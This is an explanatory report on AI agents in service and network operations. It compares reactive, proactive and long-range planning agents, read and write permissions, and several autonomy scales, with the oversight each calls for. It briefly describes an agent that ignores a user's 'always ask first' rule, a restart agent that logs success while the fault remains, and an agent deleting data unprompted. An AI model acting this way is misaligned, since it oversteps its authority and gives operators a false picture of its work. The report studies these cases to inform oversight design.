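# Reactive, proactive and long-range planning agents in operations work: levels of autonomy and the oversight each needs

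## Operations work and the three kinds of agent

Operations work means keeping a running system within its required limits and restoring it when it fails. The system may be an online service, a telecom network, a power grid, an industrial plant or a spacecraft. Operators watch measurements, answer alarms, look for causes and make changes, often with incomplete information. Companies have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs usually built around a large language model (a system trained on text that can also issue software commands). These agents look things up, decide what to do next and in some cases change the running system themselves. They can be sorted into three kinds: those that answer an operator's questions, those that watch a system and act on anomalies, and those that plan over long periods.

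The amount of operations work explains much of the interest in agents. Malik (2026), in *From Reactive to Autonomous*, describes a cloud network with more than 12 million managed devices and about 3,000 incidents a day, where common incidents took 10.2 hours on average to resolve. Its engineers kept 847 runbooks, which are written procedures for handling known kinds of problems, and had partly automated about 60% of them. Malik points out that a script specifies how to carry out a fix, but an engineer still has to judge when the fix applies.

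Engineers make that judgement using telemetry, which consists of the measurements, logs and traces that a running system sends out. A measurement might be memory use, sampled every few seconds. A log records events, and a trace follows a single request through all the services that handle it. Engineers compare this data with a service-level objective, a numerical target such as 99% of payment calls finishing within half a second. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in service operations, defines an incident as a period in which a service violates such an objective or credibly threatens to.

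### One incident, stage by stage

One example, adapted from Zhao and colleagues, can illustrate all three kinds of agent. A company releases a new version of its payment service that keeps objects in a cache with no size limit, so its memory fills up. The program pauses more and more often to look for memory it can free, and payment calls slow down. When the checkout service gets no answer in time, it sends its calls again. The extra traffic adds delay until latency (the time a call takes) exceeds its limit, and customers abandon their orders.

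Rolling back the release, or returning the payment service to the version before the change, removes the fault. Restarting the service, the obvious remedy, empties the memory and lowers latency, but the cache begins to fill again at once. After the rollback, the incident continues until latency is back within its limit and the queues of waiting work have drained.

Zhao and colleagues divide the handling of an incident into six stages, each with its own output.

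| Stage | What it produces | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A finding that behaviour is abnormal, with the period affected and the severity | Payment latency has climbed since the release and is over its limit |
| Triage | Related alerts grouped into one incident, with an owner | Alarms from checkout, payments and the queues go to the payments team as one incident |
| Localization | A ranking of the places most likely to hold the cause | The payment service and its new release rank above checkout |
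| Diagnosis | A causal account, with evidence and a statement of what is uncertain | The cache fills the memory, the program pauses, and repeated calls make it worse |
| Mitigation | A plan, an action or a handover that restores the objective | Roll back the release, then check latency and queues |
| Learning | A new or better runbook, test or alarm | An alarm on steady memory growth and a release test for caches without a limit |

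A tool can do well at one stage and still mislead the team at the next. Repeated calls and queues can make a healthy service look worse than the faulty one, so a tool that detects the problem promptly may send the team to checkout instead of the faulty service. The cause with the most alarming graph is often the wrong one to fix. Zhao and colleagues avoid choosing it by defining the root cause as the earliest condition in the chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. They also measure each stage differently, judging detection by delay and false alarms and mitigation by recovery and side effects, since no single accuracy score covers both.

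Other fields divide the same work differently. The European space standards body, ECSS (2025), builds its rules for faults on board a spacecraft around detection, isolation and recovery, where isolation means keeping a failure from spreading. The spacecraft has to do much of this on its own because its operators may be out of reach. For deep-space missions, ECSS gives a typical figure of ten days of normal operation without contact, plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks the radio link. Operators of a payment service don't have to plan for such an absence, so an agent in one field may need permissions that would be hard to justify in the other.

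### What an agent is, and what it may touch

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority, reports that the OECD found around ten definitions in circulation in February 2026. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989, which oneM2M cites in its own specifications, covers any automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve its goals, which would include a thermostat.

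Zhao and colleagues set a stricter test, counting a system as agentic if it has at least two of four properties: an explicit operational goal, a record of its investigation that persists from step to step, repeated choice of what to look at or which tool to use, and a decision to stop, escalate or act that depends on new evidence. A copilot, which retrieves or drafts advice for a person who judges it and does the work, may not meet this test. ETSI's *Study on the Utilization of Agents in Autonomous Networks* (2026), from the European telecom standards body, includes copilots as agents for which a human makes the decisions. NGMN's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), from an alliance of mobile operators, also allows for agents that only make recommendations. The wider definition is more practical for comparing kinds of agent, since the narrower one would exclude many tools that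 only answer questions.

An agent's permissions matter at least as much as its type. Read access lets an agent inspect telemetry, release records and configuration. Write access lets it change the live system, for example by restarting a service, moving traffic or rolling back a release. The same software often offers both. A service mesh, the layer that carries traffic between the parts of an online service, can both display and change the routes that calls take, which is why Zhao and colleagues insist on keeping the two permissions separate. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) further divides write access into proposing a change and executing it, so an agent may be able to draft the rollback of the payment release but not apply it.

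In Zhao and colleagues' formal model, an agent at each step can run a query, run a test, take an action, hand over to a person, or stop. It can take only actions that are permitted without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of its diagnosis, but does not let it take any others. Changing the live system also alters the evidence left for later steps. For example, restarting the payment service clears the memory that an engineer would want to examine.

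### The same incident with each kind of agent

A query-answering agent works only when a person asks. In the payment case, the engineer on call receives the latency alert and asks what has changed. The agent fetches the release record, compares memory use before and after, and replies that memory use has grown steadily since the new version went live, with the graphs attached. The engineer then decides whether to roll back. Bilal and colleagues set out the steps for a nearly identical incident: retrieve the recent changes and the name of the service's owner, run a few queries chosen to separate the rival explanations, propose a fix, and send any write action through policy checks and a trial on a small part of the system. In NVIDIA's guide for telecom operators, *How Telcos Build Autonomous Networks with Agentic AI*, agents that work on demand also apply configuration changes.

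A monitoring agent watches the system and starts work when it finds an anomaly. It could notice the growth in memory before latency reaches its limit, gather the evidence that the engineer would have asked for, and open an incident with a diagnosis attached. With write access it could also act, which makes the difference between the restart and the rollback serious. If the agent may restart the payment service whenever latency is too high, and checks only that latency has come down, it will record a success each time and may restart the service several times a day while the leak remains. Spacecraft engineers have long guarded against such loops. ECSS forbids fault-handling software to trigger on a single sample of a measurement, and requires it to avoid switching endlessly between a main unit and its backup. A comparable rule for the payment service might allow one automatic restart and then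 require the agent to call a person.

A long-range planning agent pursues a goal over days or longer, and chooses and revises the steps itself. Its goal might be to keep payment latency within its limit through the holiday sales. After the rollback, it would still need to get the cache corrected, release the new version to a small share of customers, watch memory for several days because the leak is slow, and bring in extra capacity before the busiest week. If the trial release leaked again, the agent would reorder the steps or drop one. It differs from the other two kinds of agent in its planning horizon, which is how far ahead it considers the consequences of each step. NGMN describes agents that receive a lasting instruction, such as to keep latency at 15 milliseconds, and turn it into short-lived goals as conditions change. An agent could follow such an instruction for years while considering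 only the next five minutes, so a long-lived goal alone does not make it a long-range planner.

The three descriptions overlap. "Reactive" and "proactive" describe what starts an agent's work, while "long-range planning" describes how far ahead the agent looks. Either an engineer's request or an anomaly can prompt a three-month plan, for example. A single product may contain all three kinds, with one agent monitoring, another planning and a third answering staff.

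### A working vocabulary

No published standard appears to define reactive, proactive and long-range planning agents together, so the division is best treated as a working vocabulary. ETSI lists three of several ways to classify agents: by who makes the decision, by the agent's function (such as managing faults or saving energy) and by the type of action it takes. None of these produces the division used here. TM Forum's *IG1251D AN Agent Architecture v1.1.0* (2025), an industry guide to agents in telecom networks, outlines reactive and proactive behaviours. IEEE's *Proactive AI Agent Working Group* is developing a standard for proactive agents that interact with people through several channels, such as speech and images. At the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), three Chinese operators proposed a recommendation in *Levels of AI Agents in Future Networks and Services* (2025), and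 editors were still drafting *Terms and definitions related to AI agents in future networks* (2026) in June of this year.

Among finished standards, the closest match to the three kinds of agent is the ECSS standard for spaceflight. It distinguishes four ways for a spacecraft to carry out its routine work: under real-time control from the ground, by following a stored schedule, by responding to events on board, and by re-planning towards a goal. The last two resemble monitoring and long-range planning. But ECSS presents all four as autonomy levels, ranked by how much a system does without a person, and real-time control from the ground is very different from answering an operator's question.

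*Network Digital Twin and Agentic AI based Architecture for AI-driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closer still to the three kinds. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document with no official standing, by engineers from Huawei, several network operators and a university. It describes a network agent that plans and divides up the work, persistent agents for jobs such as long-term anomaly detection, and short-lived agents created on demand. However, these short-lived agents are created when the network agent needs them, whereas a query-answering agent waits for a person's request. NVIDIA also has three types: on-demand, long-running and deep-research agents. Its long-running agents both watch the network and manage recovery over long periods, so they fit two of the kinds.

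The everyday labels for the first two kinds of agent, *reactive* and *proactive*, each have several meanings. *Reactive* can describe an agent that waits for a person to start it, but *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also uses it for agents started by an event or a schedule, which would include most monitoring agents. *AI Agentic Programming* (2025), a survey of agents that write software, uses *proactive* for agents that plan their own subtasks and often work unattended for long periods, and it has no separate category for long-range planning.

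For an operator about to install an agent, what could go wrong matters more than what kind of agent it is. A query-answering agent with write access can roll back the wrong release after one badly worded request, while a planning agent with read access alone cannot, however far ahead it plans. An agent's kind alone may therefore not tell the operator how closely to supervise it.

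## What reactive and proactive mean

Agent theorists, developers of language-model agents and operations engineers use *reactive* and *proactive* differently. If an agent restarts a failing service without being asked, a developer of language-model agents would call the agent proactive. An operations engineer would call it reactive because the service is already failing. An agent theorist would also call it reactive, but because it is responding to a change in its surroundings.

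### Three usages

In agent theory, the terms go back at least to *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995), which lists four properties of an agent. Autonomy means that it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. Social ability means that it communicates with other agents. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time, and pro-activeness means that it also takes the initiative to pursue goals. A single agent has all four properties, so they are not types or ranks of agent. In one imagined scene from the paper, a digital assistant reacts to an email accepting a conference paper by alerting its owner, then proactively starts looking into travel without being told to. Wooldridge and Jennings count the user as part of the environment, so an agent that answers a question promptly is also reactive.

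In writing on language-model agents, the difference between reactive and proactive is whether someone prompted the agent. *Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes reactive agents as those that a user must invoke for each query, and proactive agents as those that act without this. The paper's system, Vigil, has worked in customer support at ByteDance's cloud platform for more than ten months. The usual support chatbot leaves a conversation once a human analyst takes over. Vigil joins at that point and reads each new message from the customer. If the message contains a question within its scope that the analyst has not dealt with, Vigil looks for an answer and posts it; otherwise it posts nothing. An operations engineer would call this reactive support, because the customers already have a problem when Vigil joins.

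Operations engineers distinguish reactive from proactive work by whether the failure has happened yet. *Machine Learning for Intelligent Optical Networks*, a 2020 survey, describes reactive methods as operators acting when alarms occur, by which time the network has lost data. Proactive methods detect a potential failure early enough to leave time for restoration. ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, makes a similar distinction. According to Splunk's *IT/ITIL Problem Management*, reactive problem management looks for the causes of incidents that have occurred, while proactive problem management tries to prevent incidents.

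AWS, Amazon's cloud business, follows the engineers' usage in the documentation for its operations agent. *Proactive incident prevention* describes a feature that looks for patterns in past incidents and recommends changes to prevent similar ones. The feature runs once a week by default, and staff can also start it manually. The same product begins investigating whenever an alert comes in, but AWS calls this autonomous incident response and keeps the word *proactive* for prevention. A customer weighing the product against another company's "proactive agent" could easily compare the wrong features.

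The meanings are probably easy to confuse because people often show both kinds of initiative at once. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, report that management research defines proactive behaviour as action that is both self-initiated and future-oriented. An employee who orders spare parts before anyone notices that stocks are low meets both conditions. Software can easily meet just one, as Vigil does when it starts by itself but deals with present problems. The AWS review is future-oriented but runs only on a schedule or when someone presses a button.

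### Four test cases

The table shows how the three usages apply to the 3 a.m. restart and to three common tools. An autoscaler is a program that adds servers when a service gets busier and removes them when it gets quieter.

| System | Agent theory | Writing on language-model agents | Operations practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that restarts a failing service at 3 a.m. | Reactive | Proactive | Reactive |
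| Scheduled nightly check | Neither, if it only follows the clock | Disputed: nobody asks that night, but a person set the time | Proactive if it looks for future trouble, reactive if it looks for existing faults |
| Autoscaler | Reactive | Proactive, if starting without a request is enough | Depends on whether it follows current load or a forecast |
| Agent that predicts a disk failure | Reactive if it only reports, pro-active if it goes on to protect the data | Depends on whether someone has to ask it | Proactive |

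One could object to how the 3 a.m. restart is classified under agent theory, because the agent might have the goal of keeping the service available, and the restart could then count as goal-directed initiative. However, a fixed rule to restart whatever stops would produce the same behaviour. It would be better evidence of initiative if the agent then looked for the memory leak that would bring the service down again the next night.

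A nightly check could find that a security certificate expires next week, which gives staff time to renew it, or that a backup failed yesterday. An engineer would call the first finding proactive but not the second, although the same program produces both on the same schedule. Knowing what starts a check therefore isn't enough to tell whether it will prevent a problem.

The autoscaler is harder to classify as reactive or proactive. If it adds servers once the existing ones are 70% busy, it is reacting to load that has already arrived, but it may still prevent an outage. If it works from a forecast, it can add servers before the load arrives. *Prepared for the Unknown*, a 2025 study of capacity forecasting, uses a classification that sorts tools by task, which avoids this difficulty. It puts disk-failure prediction under failure prediction, and autoscaling under automated actions, along with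 automated repair.

In operations practice, predicting disk failures is proactive. But if an engineer has to ask the agent each morning which disks are likely to fail, a developer of language-model agents would call the agent reactive. This is the reverse of the 3 a.m. restart. Neither usage is a stricter version of the other, so a reader who sees *proactive* in a product description has to find out which meaning the company intends.

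### Proactivity and autonomy

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026), a Google Labs position paper about agents that write software, gives a stricter definition. It defines autonomy as the ability to act without supervision, and proactivity as deciding whether and when to act without an explicit prompt. An agent that spends hours fixing a bug alone may be highly autonomous, but it is not proactive if a developer chose the task and when to start it. An agent that notices a problem nobody had mentioned, and only drafts a note about it, is proactive but has little autonomy.

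They keep the two apart because success at one is poor evidence of success at the other. Giving an agent a task and scoring the result can't show whether the agent would have recognised that the task needed doing, or that it could wait. In operations, an agent may carry out rollbacks flawlessly when engineers order them, yet be bad at judging when a rollback is due.

Bui and Evangelopoulos propose three levels of proactivity. Level 1 agents are reactive and run only when a developer starts an interaction. Level 2 agents are scheduled and run at set times or on predefined events, such as a code change. They may filter or rank what they find, but they do not learn when a particular developer would want to hear about it. Level 3 agents are situation-aware. They follow events continuously, weigh the benefit of interrupting the developer against the disruption, and can decide not to interrupt.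 They also adjust to how the developer responds.

One of the paper's examples shows what Level 3 would involve. A payment provider announces that in two weeks it will retire an old version of its interface. At first the agent should say nothing, because no test is failing and the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. Later the developer starts work on the checkout code, automatic tests begin to show warnings, and the team agrees to migrate that week. At that point the agent should notify the developer. If the developer then asks it to handle routine migration work, it can draft the change.

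Bui and Evangelopoulos found no deployed product at Level 3. Of the five coding agents they compared, they placed one at Level 1 and four at Level 2. The only Level 3 entry was a conceptual design by the software company LangChain. Their comparison relied on public documentation from before May 2026, so it could have missed undocumented features and does not cover later versions. The paper reports no measurements of how well the agents chose when to act.

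Agents for online services also appear to be mostly at Level 2. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes agents that usually start work when an existing alarm system reports an incident, handle only that incident, and then discard what they learned. The engineers who wrote the alarm rules have in effect decided when such an agent will act. The 3 a.m. restart may therefore not be proactive by Bui and Evangelopoulos's definition, though it is by Liu and colleagues', since no user invoked the agent. Vigil falls between Levels 2 and 3. It decides for itself whether to answer, but it learns mainly what to say, not when each analyst would rather be left alone.

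The stricter definition highlights a difference in how operators can oversee Level 2 and Level 3 agents. Operators can tell when a Level 2 agent will start by reading its alarm rules. A Level 3 agent changes its own policy with experience, so they would also need a record of what it detected but did not report.

### Trigger and depth

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. This definition combines looking ahead with acting without being asked, but the paper then separates the design choices involved into five dimensions. The table below applies them to the payment service whose new release leaks memory.

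| Dimension | Options | Possible choices in the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | The user's current task, or a separate one | Find more evidence about payments, or check the refund service for the same fault |
| Anticipation horizon | Help needed now, later in the current working period, or after it | Graphs for the engineer on call, a summary for later that shift, or a test for next week's release |
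| Activation trigger | A user's request, an external event, or the agent's own review | An engineer's question, a latency alert, or an unprompted look through recent releases |
| Processing timing | While people are working, or between working periods | Compare memory graphs immediately, or run long tests overnight |
| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | Draft the rollback and hold it ready, offer it to the engineer, or apply it |

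The trigger is what starts the agent's work. Oh and colleagues include a user's ongoing request among the triggers for proactive work. Suppose an engineer asks what changed in the payment service. The agent could answer and then point out that the refund service has the same fault, which the engineer hadn't asked about. An agent that normally answers questions can therefore show some initiative within a conversation.

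Schedules have no category of their own among these triggers. A nightly check could count as a response to an event (the clock reaching midnight) or as the agent's own review. Bui and Evangelopoulos group schedules with predefined events. Treating requests, schedules, events and the agent's own reviews as four separate triggers is more useful for operations work. An operator can predict exactly when a scheduled agent will run, but an event such as a network fault may start hundreds of agents at once.

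Intervention depth is how far the agent proceeds before a person has to confirm. At the *prepare* level, it gathers or organises material without presenting it or changing anything. At *suggest*, it presents its work for review, and at *execute*, it acts without further confirmation. The trigger does not determine the depth. For example, an agent started by a latency alert may only prepare a rollback, while one responding to an engineer's request may apply it.

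People also seem to judge depth separately from the quality of the work. Oh and colleagues showed 30 participants simulated histories of an agent's work over a week. In one, the agent added a suitable study session to a calendar without asking, although the user had told it always to ask first. Across such histories, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's preference to ignoring it, even though the results were correct. When the agent went back to respecting the preference, trust rose by only 1.27 points. The participants were students and professionals reading scripted histories, so the numbers may not apply to engineers in a live outage. They do suggest that a correct but unauthorised rollback could still reduce operators' trust in an agent.

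The timing of processing also made a large difference. Participants accepted correct help that competed with their ongoing work 26.7% of the time. They accepted help prepared during inactive periods 97.8% of the time, even when it needed correcting. Operators can schedule release tests and capacity reviews for inactive periods, but they have to handle a payment outage when it happens.

### Looking after the agent itself

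The computer scientist Joseph Sifakis uses the two words in yet another way in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026). His agent design separates the World (everything outside the agent) from the Self (the agent's own hardware, software and knowledge). A reactive module responds to changes in the World, and a proactive module keeps the Self in working order.

For example, when a self-driving car's battery falls below 15%, the proactive module detects that a condition for continued operation no longer holds. It lists goals that could restore that condition, such as charging at one of two stations or returning to base, compares their feasibility and cost, and passes one to the reactive module. The reactive module predicts how traffic might respond, plans a sequence of actions, carries out the first and then observes the World again. A communications agent short of memory for incoming messages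 follows the same process and may delete old messages or ask other agents to send fewer.

The reactive module therefore does all the planning, including predictions several moves ahead. In most other writing, *reactive* suggests a quick response with little thought. Sifakis also treats proactive behaviour as essential to full autonomy, since an agent that lets its battery run out needs someone to rescue it. Bui and Evangelopoulos would keep proactivity separate from autonomy. The two views are compatible because Sifakis is asking whether an agent can keep itself running over long periods, while Bui and Evangelopoulos are asking whether it picks the right moment to contribute.

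One practical difficulty in applying this design to operations work is deciding where the agent ends. If the payment service belongs to the World, restarting it is reactive, and only repairs to the agent's own software are proactive. *Leveraging AI Agents for Autonomous Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a telecom application that Sifakis co-wrote, instead gives service availability as an example of the agent's own state. By that reasoning, restoring a failing service would be proactive.

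The same telecom paper mixes several other meanings. Its agent continually adjusts how a base station encodes data for radio transmission. One process, the "short proactive flow", predicts the error rate a few transmissions ahead and changes the encoding before data is lost, which matches the engineers' usage. Another, the "full proactive flow", begins with input from a user, who may want the agent to pursue different aims. In most writing on language-model agents, an agent that waits for a user's input is reactive.

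### Usage from here on

From here on, this report calls an agent *proactive* if it starts work without a person's request and *reactive* if it waits for one. This is the looser usage found in writing on language-model agents. Work that prevents a failure is *preventive*, whether or not a person requested it. The 3 a.m. restart is therefore proactive but not preventive. If an engineer has to ask an agent for a disk-failure forecast, the forecast is preventive work by a reactive agent.

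The looser usage is easier to apply in operations work because operators can usually tell from an agent's settings what starts it, while it is much harder to establish whether the agent weighs up a situation before acting. It also includes agents that start from alarms, most of which the stricter definition would exclude even though they can change a live system while operators are asleep. Its drawback is that a simple restart rule and an agent with judgement both count as proactive, so any comparison between agents also has to state the trigger and the intervention depth.

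"Long-range planning" refers to how far ahead an agent plans, not what triggers it to act. Oh and colleagues also treat anticipation horizon and trigger as separate design choices. Neither taking many steps nor having a long-lived goal makes an agent a long-range planner. For example, an agent that restarts 500 servers one after another takes many steps but may never look beyond the next server. Bui and Evangelopoulos describe a long-horizon task as one where useful evidence arrives over time and the right action can change as it does.

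## Scales for measuring autonomy

An agent's trigger and planning horizon don't determine how much it does without a person. Engineers have ranked this since the 1970s, on scales with four to eleven levels. The scales rank different things, such as who makes a decision, how much of a job the machine covers, or what it may do without asking. An agent at Level 4 on one scale may therefore need closer supervision than an agent at Level 4 on another.

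### Ten levels and four stages

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed the best-known scale, for remotely steered undersea vehicles. The link to such a vehicle can delay or distort what the operator sees, which was a reason to let the vehicle's computer make some decisions itself. The table follows the shorter wording that later authors generally use, and applies each level to the payment service whose new release leaks memory.

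| Level | What the computer does | In the payment incident |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The engineer works out the remedy alone |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Restart, rollback, more memory or diverted traffic |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Restart or rollback |
| 4 | Recommends one | Rollback |
| 5 | Acts on its recommendation if the person approves | Rolls back once the engineer agrees |
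| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Rolls back in five minutes unless the engineer objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Rolls back and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Rolls back; the engineer has to enquire |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it sees fit | Reports only the rollbacks it considers important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Rolls back whatever the engineer wants |

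Even this scale ranks more than one thing. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much advice the computer gives, Levels 5 and 6 in whether it needs the operator's approval or can act unless the operator objects, and Levels 7 to 9 only in what it reports afterwards. Operators may well want more reporting, not less, as an agent gains freedom. ECSS, for example, requires a spacecraft to report to the ground every operationally significant action its software takes by itself, which rules out Levels 8 and 9 however good the software is.

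The ten levels also mainly concern choosing an action and carrying it out. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added the work that comes before, dividing a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can choose a separate level of automation for each stage. In the payment incident, an investigating agent with read access mainly automates the first two stages, while a simple restart rule mainly automates the last two.

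| Stage | Investigating agent | Restart rule |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: chooses its own queries across logs, measurements and release records | Low: reads one latency figure |
| Analysing it | High: traces the delay to the cache in the new release | None: does not look for a cause |
| Deciding | Low: offers the engineer two options | High: always selects a restart |
| Acting | None: cannot change the service | High: restarts the service itself |

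An average would put both systems near the middle of the scale, although only the restart rule can change the live service. The investigating agent might give the engineer a convincing but wrong diagnosis, while the restart rule might hide the leak for weeks.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how much. They argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it, so designers should first consider its effects on people, such as their workload and awareness of the situation, and then its reliability and the consequences of its errors.

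Experiments suggest that the choice of stage matters at least as much as the overall amount of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports an experiment in which people worked on a simulated control task while a computer took over different parts of it. Having the computer carry out decisions helped most in normal operation, but people then coped worse when the automation failed. When the computer chose among the options, people had less work and a better awareness of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. When person and computer drew up the list of options together, they did worse than either did alone, which a designer using a single low-to-high scale of automation would probably not expect.

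### From driving to AI agents

The most familiar levels today are those for cars, defined in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE International. At Level 0 the driver does everything. At Level 1 the car helps with one function, and at Level 2 with several together, such as steering and speed, but the driver has to stay engaged. A Level 3 car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under those conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

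The most important boundaries are between Levels 2 and 3 and between Levels 3 and 4, because the driver's duties change there. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, and at Level 4 the driver no longer has to serve as the backup. A level describes a driving function in a particular setting, not the whole car, so a car that drives itself at Level 4 on mapped city streets may be unable to do so on a mountain road.

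*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the driving levels to AI agents in general. It keeps the six steps but replaces the driver with a "principal", the person or group that directs the agent. At A.0 the agent can act only as the principal dictates. At A.1 it performs a single automated task, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stands ready to take control. At A.3 it performs most tasks but needs the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 it performs all tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight in others, and at A.5 it performs all tasks without oversight.

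The adaptation loses some precision. Driving is one job with known parts, but operations work has no fixed list of tasks, so it is unclear what performing "most" of them means. Suppose an agent resolves nine out of ten payment incidents by restarting a service, but doesn't resolve the tenth, which is the faulty release. It performs most tasks independently by count, but perhaps not by importance. Any company that rates an agent at A.3 would have to say which tasks it counted.

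Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside the complexity of the agent's goals, the generality of its abilities and its *efficacy*, or power to affect its surroundings. They rate efficacy from E.0 to E.5, based on how much an agent can change and where it operates. An agent that can only observe rates E.0 in any environment. An agent that can take a few limited actions in the physical world rates E.3, the same as an agent with substantial influence that works only through people. The top rating, E.5, is for agents with comprehensive control of a physical environment, such as critical infrastructure.

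Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings separate an agent that plans for months with read access from one that controls a power grid, even if nobody closely supervises either. The categories fit some computer services badly. An agent that changes a live payment service, for example, is not working in a simulation that engineers can reset, but it also handles no physical objects and needs no person to carry out its decisions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the ratings as initial guidance and expect the weights to change for particular uses.

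They also consider full autonomy, the top of the scale, undesirable unless the agent's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited and its behaviour reliably matches what people want. Few agents that run a live network or plant could meet the first condition.

### The role left to the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the person instead of the machine. They rank agents by the role that remains for the user, which gives five levels:

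- **Operator (Level 1).** The engineer runs the investigation and calls on the agent for a query or a summary. The agent may offer suggestions unprompted, but it does not carry them out without approval.
- **Collaborator (Level 2).** Engineer and agent share the planning and the work. The engineer can edit the plan and take over the agent's part at any time.
- **Consultant (Level 3).** The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the engineer's knowledge and preferences along the way. The engineer can pause it and request changes but may not be able to take over directly.
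- **Approver (Level 4).** The agent contacts the engineer only when it cannot continue, needs a password or other credential, or wants permission for a consequential action.
- **Observer (Level 5).** The engineer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it.

Feng and colleagues describe one agent at all five levels, with the same model, tools and request each time, to show that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A company can make a very capable agent consult an engineer before every step, or let a simple one work alone on a narrow task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. In operations work, agency depends largely on the agent's tools and write access.

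Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which causes two problems when operators apply the scale to live systems. First, the user can be another AI agent. If a second agent approves a payment agent's rollbacks, the payment agent would be at Level 4 even though no person took part. Second, an agent that starts from a latency alert has received no request, so it is unclear whether its user is the engineer on call, the team that wrote the alarm rule or the alarm system itself.

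Feng and colleagues' proposed test also fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is a design decision. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, and so on until the agent succeeds often enough. The evaluator then assigns the level based on the least involvement the agent needed. This measures how much help the agent needs, which depends largely on its capability. An agent that can roll back releases well on its own would score Level 5, even if its company makes it wait for approval every time. The test is still useful for deciding how much freedom an agent could handle, and Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the result. Operators would have to record separately how much freedom they gave the agent.

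### Scales made for operations

Zhao and colleagues built their scale for agents that run online services. They rank levels of authority and place each system at the highest level it exercises without a new human decision.

| Level | What the system may do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| L0: Offline analytic | Score, classify or rank data that someone supplies | Interpret the result and act |
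| L1: Copilot | Retrieve, summarise, explain and recommend | Select the evidence and carry out every action |
| L2: Read-only investigator | Choose and run its own queries, one after another | Approve conclusions and all changes |
| L3: Supervised operator | Prepare a limited action, or carry it out after explicit approval | Authorise the change |
| L4: Bounded closed loop | Detect, investigate and carry out reversible actions approved in advance | Set the policy and review exceptions |

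Zhao and colleagues rate capability separately from autonomy, by which stages of an incident a system can handle. A better model, fluent language or a larger team of cooperating agents does not raise a system's autonomy level.

Zhao and colleagues rate what each system did when its developers evaluated it, not what its design might permit, so systems get no credit for untested features. However, if a company installs an L1 product with far broader permissions than anyone tested, the published level would understate what the product can do. The scale's highest level covers reversible actions from an approved set. An agent that deletes customer data on its own initiative therefore has no level, presumably because Zhao and colleagues would not want anyone to run it.

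Telecom operators and their suppliers use the TM Forum's six-level scale, which runs from manual operation at Level 0 to a fully autonomous network at Level 5. The scale divides network operation into tasks: carrying out changes, monitoring the network's state, analyzing it, making decisions, and setting the intent (what the network should achieve). For each level, it specifies whether people, the system or both perform each task. Systems take over carrying out changes first and setting the intent last. At Level 3, people and systems share analysis and decisions. The system does both in selected situations at Level 4 and in all situations at Level 5.

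The TM Forum's order is almost the reverse of that used by Zhao and colleagues, who allow an agent to investigate alone at L2 but not to carry out changes until L3. Both orders suit the systems they describe. Network automation began with scripts that carried out changes people had decided on, whereas agents based on language models began by reading and summarising. The investigating agent in the payment incident would clearly be L2 on Zhao and colleagues' scale. It has no natural place on the TM Forum's scale, because it analyses like a Level 4 system but carries out no changes.

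Spacecraft engineers have two scales that differ even more. ECSS numbers its four levels for routine operations E1 (real-time control from the ground), E2 (a stored schedule), E3 (responses to events) and E4 (re-planning towards a goal). The current edition, which replaced ECSS (2008) in October 2025, ranks data storage separately. At D1 a spacecraft keeps the essential data through a failure or a loss of contact with the ground, and at D2 it can store everything. Fault handling has separate requirements, so even a spacecraft that follows a schedule, at E2, may replace a failed unit by itself. The spacecraft must start recovery actions suited to its mission without waiting for the ground, and must enter a stable safe state if it cannot continue. Controllers decide when it leaves that state. They can also switch off an autonomous function, which in normal operation must then stay off until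 they switch it back on.

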